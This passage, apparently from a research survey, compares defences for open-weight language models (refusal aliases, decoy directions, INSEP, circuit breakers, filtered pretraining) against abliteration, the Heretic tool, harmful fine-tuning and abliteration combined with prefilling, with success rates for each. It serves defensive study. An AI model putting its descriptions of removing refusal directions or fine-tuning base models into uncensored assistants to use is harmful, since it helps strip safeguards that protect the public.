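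The edit damaged the retrained models more than the ordinary ones. The retrained Llama-2 lost about 5 points on a knowledge test, and 11 percent of its answers became incoherent. That damage would put off someone who wants a useful uncensored model, and it suggests that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other behaviour. But the largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the only attack was basic abliteration without fine-tuning.

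Another approach is to disguise the refusal signal. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices that produce this signal so that they instead produce a small random pattern, the alias. Later matrices need edits too, so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. The model should behave as before, but an attacker who compares averages finds a weaker trace of refusal.

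Truong measured refusal with a score that is higher when a model refuses more. Abliteration lowered the score of an unprotected Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7, while the protected version scored 7.8 after the same attack. The untouched Gemma-2-9B scored 7.1. After abliteration, it scored −16.0 without protection and −1.3 with it, so the attack still removed much of the protected model's refusal. The protection also reduced Gemma's score on school maths problems from 56 to 34 percent. Truong tested only abliteration, not fine-tuning.

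*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that leaves the model's real refusal signal in place and adds a much stronger false one. The attacker's calculation then finds mostly the decoy, and removing it leaves refusal working. Building the decoy takes about two minutes on one graphics card. Muhamed and colleagues compared the method with earlier defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LAT trains a model to refuse while its activations are disturbed, and ReFAT does the same while the refusal signal is removed. Circuit breakers and RepBend change how the model represents harmful material internally. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version answered.

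| Defence | Basic removal of the refusal direction | Heretic, best of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Decoy | 1.8 | 18.0 |

LAT and ReFAT perform very well in the first column but offer almost no protection in the second. The second column is the better guide to what would happen after a release because so many makers use Heretic. Even RepBend failed against an attacker who re-estimated the refusal direction after each removal. Under that attack, the worst results were 58 percent for RepBend, 60 for ReFAT, 65 for a version of the decoy and 75 for circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune, so they didn't test fine-tuning attacks.

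The widest comparison comes from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, who tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their own defence, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. It reduces this quantity:

d = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless)² ÷ (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 16 ÷ 2 = 8. If training moves the means to 3 and 2 and raises both variances to 2, d falls to 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and the two groups overlap heavily. The method also trains the model to keep refusing the same requests, so refusal must depend on something other than that direction.

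On Qwen2.5-7B, Heretic produced a harm score of 0.85 without protection, 0.60 with ART and 0.17 with INSEP. ReFAT and circuit breakers gave no protection. Truong's aliases had the lowest score, 0.05, but only because the model was broken. Barely half of its answers were coherent or addressed the question.

INSEP's lead may be smaller than it looks, because Brugere and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark, and ran the other methods with default settings. When they searched for better settings, most methods improved. The attacks also used requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although a further test used requests outside that data.

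None of this carried over to fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, an unprotected Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.73, and the seven protected versions scored between 0.71 and 0.79. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it didn't distinguish between the defences. The defences' failure against fine-tuning is probably the paper's most important result for a developer deciding whether to rely on one of them.

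Direct editing methods have also changed. All the edits in these comparisons begin by estimating refusal directions, but Young reports that Heretic's current default is arbitrary-rank ablation, which doesn't estimate one. Defences that add a decoy direction or disguise the real one could be much less effective against it. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that may depend less on hiding any one direction, because it disables every refusal mechanism found so far and trains the model to refuse without them.

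Aliases and decoys also can't protect a model if an attacker already has its original weights, as with any model that is already public, because the attacker can edit those instead. Developers such as Alibaba and Meta publish base models alongside their chat models, and a modifier can fine-tune a base model into an uncensored assistant without touching the protected chat model.

### Knowledge that was never learned

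An edit that removes refusals can't restore facts that a filtered model never learned, so somebody has to teach them to the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning it takes to restore filtered-out knowledge, using models of 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the main training text. They then tried two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs. The filtered models still did poorly on the biology questions after 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps.

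Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Filtered models scored at about chance on that version before any attack.

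Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was included. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both fine-tuned and given documents. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not gain much from the model. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if a capable model can combine many documents into a plan.

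They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would interfere with later learning. The training often raised the filtered models' scores instead, perhaps because the text was close enough to real biology to help with guessing.

Filtering seems to work for knowledge because precise facts come from a small number of documents. A tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise facts, and models that other researchers trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. This study did not test abliteration on a filtered chat model, because its biology models had no refusals to remove. The argument that abliteration can't restore missing knowledge is strong, but it is based on how the method works rather than on a test.

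### Losing a safeguard by accident

Filtering differs most clearly from the other defences after harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on encyclopedia articles, circuit breakers quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not rise. Someone who adapted a filtered model to an unrelated subject would probably leave this protection intact without knowing it existed.

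Refusals are more fragile. After harmless fine-tuning in TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35, and the best protected version that Hossain and colleagues single out scored 0.26. After harmful fine-tuning, both scored 0.85. The scores for harmless fine-tuning probably overstate the damage typically done by accident, because TamperBench searches for the most harmful settings. A company adapting a model to its own documents would choose settings for quality and might do less damage.

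Modifiers can repair some of the damage their changes do to a model's safety, but only if they notice the problem and want to fix it. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite work in which adding a "safety vector" to the weights restored refusals after harmless fine-tuning. They also cite work that preserved safety in a merged model by including safety examples in the data that guided the merge.

Merging would probably weaken a safeguard that consists of a change to the weights, because averaging the protected model equally with an unprotected relative keeps only half of that change. Whether half is enough could vary greatly between defences. Quantization might matter most for methods such as Truong's, in which later matrices compensate for small changes in earlier ones, because rounding could make that compensation inexact. Both effects would take little work to measure.

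Chains of modifications have received little more attention. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* combined abliteration with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Abliteration alone succeeded on 41 percent of requests to a SEAM-protected Llama with 3 billion parameters, and the combination succeeded on 80 percent. None of these studies abliterated a protected model and then fine-tuned it, as some makers do with ordinary models.

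The table gives the results by method. "Not covered" means the studies named above report no clear result, though other researchers may have one.

| Safeguard | Harmful fine-tuning | Harmless fine-tuning | Direct editing | Merging or quantization | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR, SEAM, Booster) | Failed at full strength; TAR helped slightly | Not covered | SEAM failed; TAR's results conflict | Not covered | SEAM failed against editing with prefilling |
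| Circuit breakers | Failed | Failed | Held on some models, failed on others | Not covered | Failed against fine-tuning with supplied documents |
| LAT and ReFAT | Failed | Not covered | Held against basic edits on one model, failed against Heretic | Not covered | Not covered |
| ART | Failed alone | Not covered | Partly held | Not covered | Partly held against editing with prefilling |
| Longer refusals | Not covered | Not covered | Held against basic edits on small models | Not covered | Not covered |
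| Aliases | Failed | Not covered | Partly held, sometimes by breaking the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Decoys | Not covered | Not covered | Held against basic edits, weakened under repeated ones | Not covered | Not covered |
| INSEP | Failed | Not covered | Mostly held | Not covered | Not covered |
| Filtered pretraining data | Held for 10,000 steps, including LoRA | Held | Not covered | Not covered | Failed against fine-tuning with supplied documents |
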